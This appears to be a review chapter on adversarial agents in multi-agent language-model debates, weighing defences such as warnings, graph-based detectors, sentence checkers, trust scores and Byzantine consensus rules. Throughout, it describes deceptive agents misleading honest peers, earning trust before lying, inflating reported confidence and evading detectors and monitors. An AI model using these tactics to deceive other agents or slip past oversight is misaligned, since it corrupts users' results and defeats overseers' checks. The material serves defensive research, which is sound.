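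That advantage disappeared on open-ended requests. Wolf and colleagues used 805 requests from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a model compares each response with one by GPT-4 and the win rate is adjusted for length. Llama-3.1-70B won 38.1% of comparisons on its own and 49.2% as the final model in the mixture. One deceptive agent in the second layer lowered the second figure to 37.9%, erasing the mixture's benefit. Larger final models produced better responses, but their win rates fell by about as much when the deceptive agent was present.

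The deceptive agent in that test was a 405-billion-parameter Llama, which lowered the system's win rate by 11.3 points. An 8-billion-parameter Llama in the same role lowered it by 7.0 points and the larger Mixtral-8x22B by only 4.5, so the damage did not rise steadily with model size. The win rate measures the quality of a whole response, not how often the deceptive agent got its own conclusion accepted.

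### An agent from another model family

An agent built on a different model family might notice errors that copies of one model share, but it might also be hostile.

Nilayam and colleagues compared three-agent panels that differed in only one member. The first panel had three copies of Llama-3.1-70B. In the second, an honest gpt-oss-120b replaced one copy, and in the third, gpt-oss-120b had instructions to argue for a wrong answer. They tested each panel three times on 262 problems from the two hardest levels of MATH. Each debate had five rounds, and the agents answered independently in the first.

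The table covers the honest Llama agents. Its first four rows describe the first exchange, and its last two compare the agents' accuracy before and after the whole debate.

| Measure | Three Llama agents | Honest outsider | Adversarial outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-revision rate | 89.1% | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| Answers changed | 12.3% | 42.2% | 44.2% |
| Answers changed to a wrong one | 11.0% | 14.8% | 39.8% |
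| Answers changed to the correct one | 1.3% | 27.3% | 4.4% |
| Accuracy at the start | 44.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Accuracy at the end | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |

As with the adversarial copy of Llama, the harmful-revision rate doesn't reflect the damage. It barely changed because harmful changes and all changes rose by about the same factor. Agents in the uniform panel changed about 12 of every 100 answers, including 11 to a wrong answer. With the adversarial outsider, agents changed about 44 of every 100, including 40 to a wrong answer, and their final accuracy was about half as high.

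With the honest outsider, many more answers changed to the correct one than in the uniform panel, and slightly more changed to a wrong one. The improvement therefore came from more corrections, though the same rate can make it look like the result of fewer mistakes.

The honest outsider may have helped mainly because it was better at mathematics. The Llama agents' accuracy rose from 43.8% to 69.8% after a single exchange. That would hardly be possible unless the outsider was right far more often than they were. Nilayam and colleagues did not test an honest outsider of equal ability, so they can't separate the value of variety from the value of a stronger peer. *MADA-RL* (2026), which trained small models to debate, calls diversity among agents plausibly helpful but unconfirmed after ten training runs. Wynn and colleagues tested mixed panels of weaker models, which often lost accuracy even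 though every agent was honest.

The effects were much smaller with GPT-4.1, which started at about 76% accuracy on the same problems. The uniform panel had a harmful-revision rate of 73.6% and a final accuracy of 74.8%. The honest outsider lowered the rate to 58.8% and raised final accuracy to 81.4%. With the adversarial outsider, the rate was 75.7% and final accuracy barely changed, at 74.5%.

### How likely a hostile outsider would have to be

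A developer may not know whether an outsider is honest. Nilayam and colleagues calculate a break-even probability, above which adding it does more harm than good on average. Let q be the probability that the outsider is hostile, and let b, h and a be the harmful-revision rates in the uniform panel, with an honest outsider and with an adversarial one. The expected rate after adding the outsider is

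(1 − q) × h + q × a,

which is lower than b as long as

q < (b − h) ÷ (a − h).

For the Llama panel, this is (89.1 − 35.2) ÷ (90.0 − 35.2), or 98.4%. Taken literally, that result would mean the developer should add an outsider that is almost certainly hostile.

That conclusion depends on using the rate that does not show the adversary's damage. With final accuracy instead, an honest outsider adds 29.3 points and a hostile one subtracts 20.0, so adding an outsider breaks even when the probability that it is hostile is 29.3 ÷ 49.3, or about 59%. The next table compares the two calculations and includes results for a panel of very small models on grade-school problems.

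| Honest agents and questions | Accuracy gain, honest outsider | Accuracy loss, adversarial outsider | Break-even, harmful-revision rate | Break-even, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard MATH problems | 29.3 points | 20.0 points | 98.4% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, hard MATH problems | 6.6 points | 0.3 points | 87.6% | 96% |
| Llama 1B, grade-school problems | 3.6 points | 6.9 points | 76.5% | 34% |

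The two calculations rank the panels differently. Judged by final accuracy, the small-model panel should accept an outsider only if the chance of it being hostile is below about one in three. The 96% figure for GPT-4.1 is based on a loss of 0.3 points, which is too small to measure reliably.

All these thresholds give a new error the same weight as a missed correction. Nilayam and colleagues note that the threshold should be lower for a developer who considers new errors worse. They used an adversary with simple instructions, and a trained one would presumably do more damage and lower the threshold further.

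### When an adversary already has a seat

An honest agent running a different model can also help a panel that already includes an adversary. Nilayam and colleagues started with three copies of one model, one of them adversarial, then replaced one of the two honest copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b. The table shows the flip rate on questions that every honest agent initially answered correctly.

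| Honest agents and questions | No adversary | Adversary, two honest copies | Adversary, one honest copy and an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard MATH problems | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard MATH problems | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, SciBench | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

On the Llama panel, the outsider cut the flip rate from 30.8% to 6.1%, below the rate without an adversary. Part of this drop may be because the last column counts the outsider's own answers among those of the honest agents, and a model that is good at mathematics is unlikely to abandon a correct answer.

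The remaining Llama agent still seems to have become harder to mislead. One lost answer is enough to count a question as flipped, so that agent lost at most 6.1% of its correct answers on the questions counted. With two honest Llama agents, at least one went wrong on 30.8% of questions, so their average loss was at least 15.4%. This comparison is approximate because the two sets of questions differ somewhat.

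For GPT-4.1, the outsider helped most clearly on SciBench, where it lowered the flip rate from 7.3% to 2.6%, still above the 0.4% seen without an adversary. On the MATH problems, the adversary barely raised the flip rate even without the outsider, and the confidence intervals with and without the outsider overlap slightly.

The GPT-4.1 adversary may have both hurt and helped accuracy on those problems. Honest agents finished with 1,173 correct answers both with and without it, but 78 answers were correct only without it and another 78 only with it. Nilayam and colleagues found that the adversary sometimes kept agents on a wrong answer and sometimes kept them from changing a correct one. Ordinary variation between runs could also produce equal numbers of changes in each direction.

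They also tried four versions of this adversary's message, from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation. The flip rates were 7.5%, 5.4%, 5.8% and 10.0%, with no steady trend. This is only weak evidence that argument quality doesn't matter, because the adversary had little effect on this panel to begin with.

### More rounds

Amayuelas and colleagues also ran three-agent debates of up to nine rounds, and extra rounds often lowered accuracy further. The table shows when the losses occur in the debates by Nilayam and colleagues, giving the accuracy of the honest agents from the original family after each exchange.

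| Panel | Start | One exchange | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, honest outsider | 43.8% | 69.8% | 71.2% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, adversarial outsider | 43.7% | 34.2% | 24.4% | 21.6% | 21.8% |
| Llama 1B, honest outsider | 42.5% | 46.1% | 44.2% | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| Llama 1B, adversarial outsider | 42.2% | 36.2% | 32.7% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

Stopping the Llama-3.1-70B debates after one exchange would have kept about 95% of the gain from an honest outsider and avoided more than half of the loss from an adversary. The small models would also have done better with a single exchange, even when everyone was honest. A short debate is therefore the better choice for these panels, whether or not the outsider is hostile.

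More rounds of debate made little difference in *MADBench*. Three cooperating adversaries overturned 28.30% of correct results after one round, 26.92% after two and 33.33% after three. With only about 50 questions in each test, these differences amount to two or three questions.

Without an adversary, adding debate rounds has mixed results. In *M3MAD-Bench*, accuracy fluctuated or levelled off with more rounds, and on MATH it fell slightly. *L-MAD* found a gradual decline in legal reasoning, which it attributes to agents criticising valid arguments until they talk one another out of them. *MADA-RL* found diminishing returns. *The Value of Variance* (2026) reports gains of about two to three points for every five extra rounds on a mixed panel of five. That gain is small for so much extra computation, and one hostile agent could easily erase it.

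### What each agent can read

Agents can also differ in their sources of information. In one *MADBench* attack, the adversary plants false documents in the databases of three of the five agents instead of joining the debate. The attack overturned 60.38% of correct results, about three quarters of the rate for a single agent that read the same documents.

One question was which American experimental physicist won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics. The correct answer was John Clauser, but the planted documents named John Clarke. Three agents answered Clarke, the two with clean databases answered Clauser, and no agent changed its answer during the debate. The orchestrator chose Clauser because the reports for Clarke lacked reliable support. A majority vote would have returned Clarke, which was also the single agent's answer.

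Giving agents separate sources can also make a system more fragile if the sources don't overlap. In another version of their reading test, Wolf and colleagues divided the passage so that each agent saw a different excerpt. With Mixtral-8x22B as the final model, accuracy fell from 92.8% with truthful agents to 44.3% with one deceptive agent, not far above the model's 37.9% with no advice.

The researchers then removed the deceptive agent's message, which meant the final model also lost that agent's excerpt. Accuracy still rose by 15 to 45 points, depending on the final model and the type of deception, so missing information did less harm than a lie about it. The clean databases in *MADBench* helped because two agents could answer the whole question without the others. When only one agent has an excerpt, no other agent can use the text to contradict it.

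### Which changes suit which tasks

For mathematics and factual questions, the evidence best supports using strong models that reason before answering. Adding honest agents also helps on these questions, as long as the adversary can't add its own at the same rate. A capable outside agent is most useful on problems that the existing agents often get wrong, but a hostile one also does those agents the most harm. The evidence from Llama-3.1-70B suggests that a developer who can't vouch for the outsider should at least limit the debate to one exchange.

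There is less reason to use a stronger model when it has to rely on other agents for information or write an open-ended response. For questions about long documents, giving several agents the full text is probably safer than dividing it among them. Legal reasoning seems to benefit from a few more agents and fewer rounds, though that result comes from debates without an adversary. Smaller groups are more likely to succeed when they only have to agree on a common choice.

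The evidence in favor of mixed panels comes from tests with adversaries that were given instructions but not trained. Ju and colleagues tested their trained adversary only on panels whose agents all ran the same model, so it is still unknown whether an honest agent running a different model would protect the others from an adversary trained against them.

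## Warning the agents and identifying the adversary

A developer who can't change which agents take part in a debate can still warn the honest ones that another agent may be lying. This is the easiest defence to add because it takes only a sentence or two in their instructions.

In 2024, Amayuelas and colleagues tried such a warning on TruthfulQA with all five of their models. With most of the models, the warning made the vote more accurate and lowered agreement with the adversary. They concluded that a simple alert is not enough, and Kraidia and colleagues agreed in 2026.

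### How the wording changes the result

Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, tested warnings in more detail. In their basic set-up, a leader solves a problem with help from one adviser, which is the adversary. The leader can consult it up to five times and must reconsider its own answer before making it final. Both agents are copies of GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model.

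The main problem was to calculate the pressure loss in a water pipe. For slow, smooth flow, the friction factor is 64 divided by the Reynolds number. The adviser claimed it was 25 divided by the Reynolds number, which gives a pressure loss of 0.125 pascals instead of 0.32.

Without a warning, the leader accepted the wrong answer in every trial. When warned to beware of the adviser's misleading advice, it rejected the wrong answer in 47% of trials. Calling the adviser merely "imprecise" lowered that rate to about 30%, and adding that its suggestions had proved wrong in the past raised it to 63%. Each version had only about 30 trials, so the gap between 47% and 63% could be chance, but the difference between a clear warning and no warning is too large to be chance.

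Letting the leader write at length helped more than a stronger warning. The standard instructions included one to be concise, and without it the leader rejected the wrong answer in up to 87% of trials. Wiesmeier and colleagues suggest that a wordier leader is more likely to solve the problem itself first.

A warning also helps less when the error is hard to find. In a beam problem, the warned leader accepted fewer than 10% of the adviser's answers when they used the wrong cross-section shape, but significantly more when they used the right shape with its axes swapped. In a division problem, the leader accepted the wrong answer half the time because it attributed the difference to rounding.

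Numbering the advisers also made the leader harder to mislead. When two misleading advisers spoke before and after an honest one, they misled the leader in 26.7% of trials if the advisers were numbered and 77% if they were anonymous. A warned agent seems to need some way to connect a doubtful claim to the peer that made it.

### Whether warned agents also reject good advice

Wiesmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a leader that distrusts all advice would look perfectly robust in the basic set-up, because the only adviser is dishonest. They also count any answer other than the adviser's as a rejection, even if it is wrong. In the pipe problem, GPT-4o never accepted the adviser's wrong answer, but it gave the correct one only 62% of the time.

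When the warned leader had only honest advisers, it kept looking for a misleading one that did not exist. The discussions grew longer, and more of them ended without a decision. The leader did better with one honest adviser followed by one or two misleading ones. A warning can therefore waste time and prevent a decision, but these results don't show how often it makes a leader reject a correct answer.

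Mentioning possible adversaries also made agents reach agreement less often in the game by Berdoz and colleagues. A fair test of a warning in debate would use panels with no adversary and count the wrong answers that agents correct after reading a peer's response, with and without the warning.

### Why a wrong message does not identify its sender

A developer can add a detector that identifies the adversary instead of asking every agent to be suspicious. Detection is difficult because an honest agent can send the same message as an adversary.

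*SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) gives an example from its detector's training data. A passage about lightning reports that it kills an average of one person a day in the United States and advises people to stay out of water. The question asks which of four statements is not true, and the correct choice is the statement that swimming during a thunderstorm is a good idea. One response instead chooses the statement that about one person a day dies, because an average does not mean exactly one death every day. An adversary might use this quibble to defend an assigned answer, but an honest agent that overthinks the question could easily write the same thing.

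An agent's behavior during a debate can be just as ambiguous. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes debates among three honest models that identify plant diseases from photographs. One of them, Grok-4.20, changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate. Another model still cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when explaining why it had changed its verdict. An observer who identified adversaries by their stubbornness, persuasiveness and frequent mistakes would have wrongly accused Grok.

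A detector therefore needs either a way to check the claim or a record of the agent's answers over many questions. Checking the claim can protect the panel even without identifying the dishonest agent. A record gives better evidence about the agent, but someone has to find out later which answers were correct.

### Anomalies in the graph of messages

G-Safeguard, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), treats the panel as a graph, with agents as points and messages as links. It works in three steps after each round.

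1. A language model turns each agent's past responses, and the messages on each link, into lists of numbers that represent their content.
2. A graph neural network, which is a model that works on linked data, combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents it reads. It then estimates the probability that each agent is under attack.
3. The program cuts the outgoing links of every agent it flags, so no other agent reads that agent's messages in the next round.

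Wang and colleagues trained the network on labelled discussions among copies of GPT-4o-mini, arranged in graphs with few or many links. Some agents had instructions to spread misinformation. In other discussions, the attack came through false text in an agent's memory or harmful instructions in a tool's output.

The table shows the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious responses when some had instructions to spread misinformation. The agents answered questions from MMLU and were connected in a star network.

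| Model | Before any exchange | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 20.8% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.7% | 42.6% | 20.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20.6% | 43.2% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.7% | 45.8% | 7.3% |

With G-Safeguard, the rates stayed close to their initial values, so cutting the links stopped most of the spread, even on models the detector had not trained on. G-Safeguard could do little about errors that agents made before the first exchange. Wang and colleagues also point out that it acts only after an attack has begun, when some agents may already have given in.

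They report that G-Safeguard identified attackers with over 80% accuracy on two question sets when agents had different roles. In most tests of the memory attack, accuracy was above 75%. They don't give a separate false alarm rate. When the attack came through tools, G-Safeguard raised the rate of bad responses from panels of Claude 3.5 Haiku by 3 to 8 percentage points in all four network shapes.

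A detector trained on eight agents also worked on much larger groups. In a network of 65 agents, where discussion did not follow the debate format, it cut the rate of bad responses after three rounds from 50.8% to 11.5%.

### Scores for each peer's response

SentinelNet gives each protected agent its own scoring model, a version of Qwen2.5-3B. The model takes the question, a summary of earlier rounds and one peer's response, and outputs a score that should be higher for accurate, constructive responses.

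Feng and Pan trained it on more than 100,000 pairs of responses from simulated attacks. These included the persuasion attack by Amayuelas and colleagues and the message interception by He, Lin and colleagues. Each example contains a correct response, a wrong or misleading one and a reference answer. If R is the score, training minimises

−log σ(R(correct) − R(misleading)) − α log σ(R(correct) − R(reference)),

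where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term is small when the correct response scores well above the misleading one. Feng and Pan intend the second to keep good responses in line with the facts. As written, though, it rewards scoring the debater's response above the reference answer, with nothing to keep the two scores close.

The examples distinguish good answers from bad ones, whatever the sender's motive, so an honest agent that makes a mistake should also get a low score.

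In each round, the protected agent ranks its peers, adds the k lowest to a blacklist, and ignores them for the rest of the debate. Other agents may still read them. Feng and Pan call this a credit system, but only the blacklist carries over between rounds, and it starts empty in each debate. The system therefore keeps no record of an agent's answers across questions.

Because k is fixed and the procedure has no minimum score that would clear everyone, it blacklists at least k agents even in a completely honest debate. A false-alarm rate measured only on attacked panels doesn't include these errors.

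The tests used panels of five honest agents and three adversaries, on six question sets and under six attacks, three of which SentinelNet had not been trained on. SentinelNet classified 85.9% to 92.1% of agents correctly, depending on the question set. It flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents and missed 9% to 14% of adversaries. These results are good but fall short of the "near-perfect" detection the abstract claims.

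Under the persuasion attack, the panel's accuracy rose from 70% in the first round to 90% in the third. Under an attack that inserts errors into messages, it rose from 74% to 86%. Feng and Pan report accuracy of 97% to 98% without an attack. That is surprisingly high for SCALR, one of their question sets, on which GPT-4o agents in the 2024 study started at 70%. It is therefore uncertain how much of the lost accuracy SentinelNet recovered. The scoring added about 5% to the running time.

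Feng and Pan also tested G-Safeguard, which classified only 68% to 73% of agents correctly. SentinelNet had an advantage because it was trained on half of the attacks, and Feng and Pan don't mention whether they retrained G-Safeguard on the same data.

### Checks on individual sentences

STAR, the defence that Luo and colleagues tested against their cooperating adversaries, checks what agents claim and needs no training. After each round, a language model reads the question and one agent's response, divided into sentences. It labels each sentence true or false, gives its confidence in the label and corrects any sentence it considers false. The agent's suspicion score is the sum of the confidence values for the sentences labelled false.

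An agent with a score above 0.3 counts as suspicious. The program inserts the corrections into that agent's response before the other agents read it, and leaves that agent's answer out of the final vote. The other agents can still use anything true in the response.

In one example, the question was why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium. The correct answer was "concert", and the adversary argued for "building". The checker accepted two sentences about the stadium's need for power but rejected the conclusion that the building's reliance on electricity mattered most. Its confidence in that rejection was only 0.40, but this was enough to flag the agent. The checker's correction explained that the band needed power for its instruments and sound system, which nearly reveals the answer.

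A threshold this low will also flag honest agents, because one sentence that the checker doubts can be enough. Luo and colleagues report a detection accuracy of over 70%, but they define this as the share of adversaries caught and give no false alarm rate. The program could flag up to three of the five agents per round, and choosing three at random would catch 60% of the adversaries on average.

The effect on the panel's answers is clearer. Luo and colleagues compared STAR with four other defences. Challenger and Inspector, which come from the 2024 study of faulty agents by Huang, Zhou and colleagues, review and correct messages, as does ARGUS. BlindGuard, like G-Safeguard, looks for anomalies in the message graph. The table shows averages over three models and three question sets, with two cooperating adversaries on a panel of five. The last column gives the amount of text processed per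 question as a multiple of the amount without a defence, where Luo and colleagues report it.

| Defence | Panel's accuracy | Target chosen | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 67.2% | 1.00 |
| Challenger and Inspector | 43.3% | 52.4% | 1.40 |
| ARGUS | 47.7% | 47.8% | 7.66 |
| BlindGuard | 48.2% | 46.4% | – |
| G-Safeguard | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |
| STAR | 69.6% | 19.2% | 2.03 |

Most of STAR's benefit came from the corrections. Accuracy was 62.7% with corrections but no exclusion from the vote, and 42.5% with exclusion alone. STAR may therefore work mainly by adding another solver that supplies correct answers, and less by identifying adversaries. Comparing STAR with a baseline that uses the same amount of computation to generate extra independent answers would help test this.

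STAR did best on general knowledge and common sense. On LogiQA's logic questions, it averaged 55.7%, slightly below G-Safeguard's 57.3%. This may be because every sentence in an argument can be true even when the conclusion does not follow. On larger panels of seven agents, three of them adversaries, STAR still averaged about 70% accuracy.

### False alarms when adversaries are rare

The attacked panels in these tests often contain many adversaries. In real use adversaries might be rare, and then most of the agents flagged by even a good detector would be honest.

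Suppose a detector catches 90% of adversaries and flags 10% of honest agents, roughly as SentinelNet did. Suppose also that each debate has five agents, and one debate in a hundred includes a single adversary. In 1,000 debates there are then 10 adversaries and 4,990 honest agents. The detector flags 9 of the adversaries and 499 of the honest agents, so fewer than 2% of the agents it flags are adversaries.

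In general, if a is the share of agents that are adversaries, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of accusations that are correct = ad ÷ [ad + (1 − a)f].

With three adversaries among eight agents, as in SentinelNet's tests, 84% of the agents flagged by the same detector would be adversaries. When adversaries are rare, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.18% for even half of the flagged agents to be adversaries. At 10%, if false alarms are independent, the detector would flag at least one agent in 41% of debates with no adversaries.

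A false alarm that silences the only agent with the correct answer removes the panel's chance of correcting itself, but silencing an honest agent that is wrong may do little harm and could even help. None of the three studies distinguishes between these two kinds of false alarm.

Accusations are more reliable when they are based on an agent's answers to many questions. Suppose one agent in 500 is an adversary that always answers wrongly, while honest agents are wrong 20% of the time, independently on each question. An adversary is then five times as likely as an honest agent to give a wrong answer. The odds that a given agent is an adversary start at 1 to 499. Four wrong answers in a row multiply those odds by 5⁴, or 625, which brings them to 625 to 499, so the agent is then slightly more likely to be an adversary than to be honest.

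This calculation is optimistic. Honest agents may get several hard questions wrong in a row, and an adversary can answer correctly until it reaches a question it wants to influence. It would then have an excellent record, which would also help it under any scheme that weights agents by past accuracy.

### Adversaries that adapt to the detector

None of the three studies tested its detector against an adversary that had learned to evade it. SentinelNet's tests included three unfamiliar attacks, and the adversaries in STAR's tests adjusted their arguments to each other's messages, but neither set of attackers adapted to the defence. G-Safeguard's tests covered other models and larger networks but kept the attackers' strategy the same.

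Feng and Pan discuss the question but do not test it. They argue that copying an honest agent's style would fail because the scorer judges meaning, that gradual distortion would eventually put an agent at the bottom of the ranking, and that colluding agents would gain little because each response gets its own score. The first argument assumes that the scorer can recognise a false claim however well an adversary presents it. A scorer with 3 billion parameters may struggle to do this against an adversary with 235 billion, the size used in their tests.

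A direct test would give the adversary a copy of the detector. Against SentinelNet, it could write several arguments for the target answer and send the one the detector scores highest, a form of Best-of-N with a different scoring model. Against STAR, it could use true but selective statements, the method described in *Lying with Truths*. Such preparation might matter a good deal, since the insider that Ju and colleagues trained usually escaped its monitor without practising against it.

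## Limiting the adversary's influence on messages and votes

A panel can limit how much any one agent's messages and votes count without having to identify the adversary. It can give more weight to agents with good records, discard messages by a fixed rule, or reduce the amount of discussion. These methods avoid relying on a detector, which mostly flags honest agents when adversaries are rare.

### Trust scores

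In the opinion model described earlier, an adversary has less influence when the honest agents pay it less attention. Abedini and colleagues tried to reduce that attention with trust scores. The panel's owner asks the agents questions with known answers and scores each agent on the answers it gives before reading its peers' messages. Every message then carries its sender's score. The agents are instructed to rank their peers by score, add up the scores behind each option, and follow the trusted agents even against a majority.

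The researchers set the scores in three ways:

- With a warm-up, the agents answer ten test questions before the real ones. An agent's score is the square of the share it got right, so 80% earns 0.64. The scores then stay fixed.
- With random checks, every agent starts at 0.5, and the owner updates the scores on a random 20% of the real questions.
- The third method starts with a warm-up and continues with random checks.

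The table shows attack success rates, as defined for the network tests, averaged over the adversary's three possible positions. In the last two columns, the adversary answered the warm-up questions correctly and lied only afterwards.

| Model | No scores | Random checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, patient adversary | Both, patient adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
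| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

When the adversary lied from the start, warm-up scores helped all five models. Random checks helped four but made MiniMax-M2.5 somewhat worse, although Abedini and colleagues report a consistent decrease.

The scores seem to do more than redirect attention. GPT-5 mini's 2% average covers three positions, so its rate with the adversary at the hub of a star can't have been much above 7%. The leaves read only the hub, and in the opinion model, how much attention they give it makes no difference. A low score probably works as a warning that leads a leaf to keep its own answer.

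Prompts that make honest agents more persuasive can also help them compete for attention, without any scores. Abedini and colleagues found that such prompts substantially lowered attack success on Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5. But a persuasive honest agent will also spread its own mistakes more effectively.

### Earning trust in order to abuse it

Fixed scores made the patient adversary far more dangerous than it would have been without any defence. Because the score is accuracy squared, an adversary that is always right during the warm-up scores 1, while two honest agents that are each right 70% of the time score 0.49 each, or 0.98 together. On a panel of three, the adversary would outweigh them both.

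The weights alone don't explain the results on larger panels. If these panels had six agents, like those in the main network tests, each honest agent in the complete network read four honest peers and one adversary. The four would outweigh the adversary as long as each got more than half of the warm-up questions right. Yet GPT-OSS-120B gave up 95% of its answers on average, so it must have given up well over 80% even in the complete network. The agents probably followed the peer with the highest score instead of adding up the scores behind each option. A program that added up the scores itself would avoid that mistake.

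Random checks after the warm-up repaired much of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than they did without trust scores.

Abedini and colleagues call this a worst case because the adversary knows which questions belong to the warm-up. But an adversary doesn't need this knowledge if it answers every question correctly except the few it wants to influence. If each question has a 20% chance of being checked, an adversary that lies three times has a 51% chance that none of its lies is checked.

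The scores depend only on first answers, so an adversary could also start with the correct answer, then switch to the target after reading its peers' responses, as an honest agent might. It would never lose trust by doing this. The researchers did not test this tactic.

Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) propose credibility scores that build up gradually from each agent's past contributions and weight the agents' outputs when the system combines them. This requires some way to judge past results, and an adversary can again build up a good record before it lies. If the scores apply only when the system combines the answers, an honest agent with an excellent record may already have adopted the target answer, and its credibility then adds weight to that answer. If the system also scores agents on answers they give after a discussion, the adversary can ruin the records of the agents it misleads.

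Trust scores suit a panel that has one owner and test questions that resemble the real ones. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that this setting differs from the threat they describe, in which agents with different interests meet in an open network without a central authority.

### What Byzantine fault tolerance guarantees

Methods from distributed computing need no record of past behaviour. Under the classical bound, N members can reach agreement despite B liars if N ≥ 3B + 1, so four members can tolerate one liar and seven can tolerate two. The panel that Ju and colleagues attacked met this bound exactly, with three honest agents and one insider, but the insider still cut the honest agents' accuracy by more than half.

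The bound guarantees only agreement, so this outcome does not contradict it. A suitable algorithm ensures that the honest agents finish with the same value and keep any value they all held at the start. If three honest agents start with the same misconception, they will therefore still hold it at the end.

The theory also assumes that honest members keep following their program whatever the adversary tells them. A language model can follow its instructions and still be talked out of a correct answer. It then argues for the target answer as the adversary does, but it isn't counted among the B faulty members in the bound. An adversary that persuades one peer on a panel of four creates a second source of the wrong answer, and the bound allows for only one.

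Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, address part of this problem by broadening the definition of a Byzantine agent. They count an honest agent as Byzantine while it gives unreliable answers, because its peers can't tell its errors from lies. Most of their panels have four strong models, two weak ones and one adversary, so by their definition three of the seven agents are Byzantine, one more than the classical bound allows. They therefore don't claim the classical guarantee, but prove weaker properties of their own method.

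### Discarding extreme values

W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced) is an algorithm for agents that must agree on a number. Each agent discards the most extreme values it receives and averages the rest with its own.

Suppose an honest agent holds 10 and receives 9, 11 and 100, the last from an adversary. The average of all four is 32.5. If the agent first drops the smallest and largest values it received, only 11 remains, and the average with its own value is 10.5. The adversary could avoid the filter by sending 10.6, but that would hardly move the average.

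This protection holds whenever an agent drops the F smallest and F largest values, where F is the maximum number of adversaries among its neighbours. If a surviving value were larger than every honest neighbour's value, adversaries must have sent both that value and the F larger ones the agent dropped. That would require F + 1 adversaries, but there are at most F. The same argument applies at the lower end, so every surviving value lies within the range of the honest values.

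Arguments have no such range. Ju and colleagues used a similar filter in their game where agents try to meet at one position and send a message with each position. Suppose the honest agents stand at 4, 9 and 12 and the insider at 10. The agent at 4 receives 9, 10 and 12, drops the lowest and highest, and keeps only the insider's 10. The agent at 9 receives 4, 10 and 12 and also keeps only the 10. The insider's number is harmless because it lies between honest ones, but two of the three honest agents read only the insider's message.

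Multiple-choice answers have no order, so option C is not a compromise between B and D. For debates, Ju and colleagues replaced the rule about extremes with one based on support. Each honest agent ignores the one dissenting peer whose answer has the fewest supporters among the messages that agent received.

Ignoring a lone dissenter works well at the start if the honest agents agree. An agent that holds the correct answer, B, and reads B, B and the wrong answer, D, ignores the message for D. If one honest peer then switches to D, the agent reads B, D and D, and it can ignore only one of the two messages for D. If the agent itself switches, the last peer defending B becomes the lone dissenter. Read literally, the rule then makes the agent ignore the correct answer and leaves it with only messages for the wrong one.

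### Weighting by confidence

CP-WBFT, the method behind the results in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, relies on confidence instead. Agents revise their answers toward those of more confident neighbours, and the system then returns the answer with the highest average confidence. It can measure confidence with a classifier that reads each model's internal activity or by asking the agents how confident they are.

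An adversary can claim any confidence it likes. When Lee and colleagues had theirs always report the maximum, 1.0, accuracy under CP-WBFT collapsed. They also point out that the original CP-WBFT study used only ten hand-picked grade-school problems. This helps explain how it could report that consensus survived when six of the seven agents were malicious.

Because an adversary can misstate its confidence, a developer could instead measure it from the probabilities the adversary's model assigns to its answer. That requires access to the model, so if the adversary runs on someone else's computer, the panel has to rely on the confidence it reports.

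### Letting the reader do the scoring

Lee and colleagues propose Self-Anchored Consensus, or SAC, in which a sender's claims about its own confidence play no part. In each round, every agent takes these steps:

1. It sends its current response to its neighbours.
2. It scores each response it receives, and its own, from 0 to 1 for correctness.
3. Among the responses that score below its own, it discards up to F of the lowest.
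4. It writes a new response after reading the remaining ones with their scores, and may keep its old answer.

The method also needs a well-connected network, because an agent with F or fewer neighbours might discard all their messages. This rules out a star network, where each outer agent has only one neighbour. Lee and colleagues require the network to be (F + 1)-robust, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. This keeps the network from splitting into isolated parts when agents discard messages.

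They also prove that every response an agent keeps scores at least as high as some reliable agent's response. This does not directly guarantee that the kept responses are true, because an agent convinced by the adversary's argument gives it a high score and keeps it.

The table shows the accuracy of the strong honest agents in complete networks, before and after six rounds. The adversary reported a confidence of 1.0 throughout.

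| Questions | Strong honest agents | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Common sense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25, competition mathematics | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

The first three rows had one adversary and two weak honest agents, while the last row had three adversaries and no weak agents. SAC preserved most of the strong agents' accuracy. On another set of 500 mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of smaller models from 68% to 72%.

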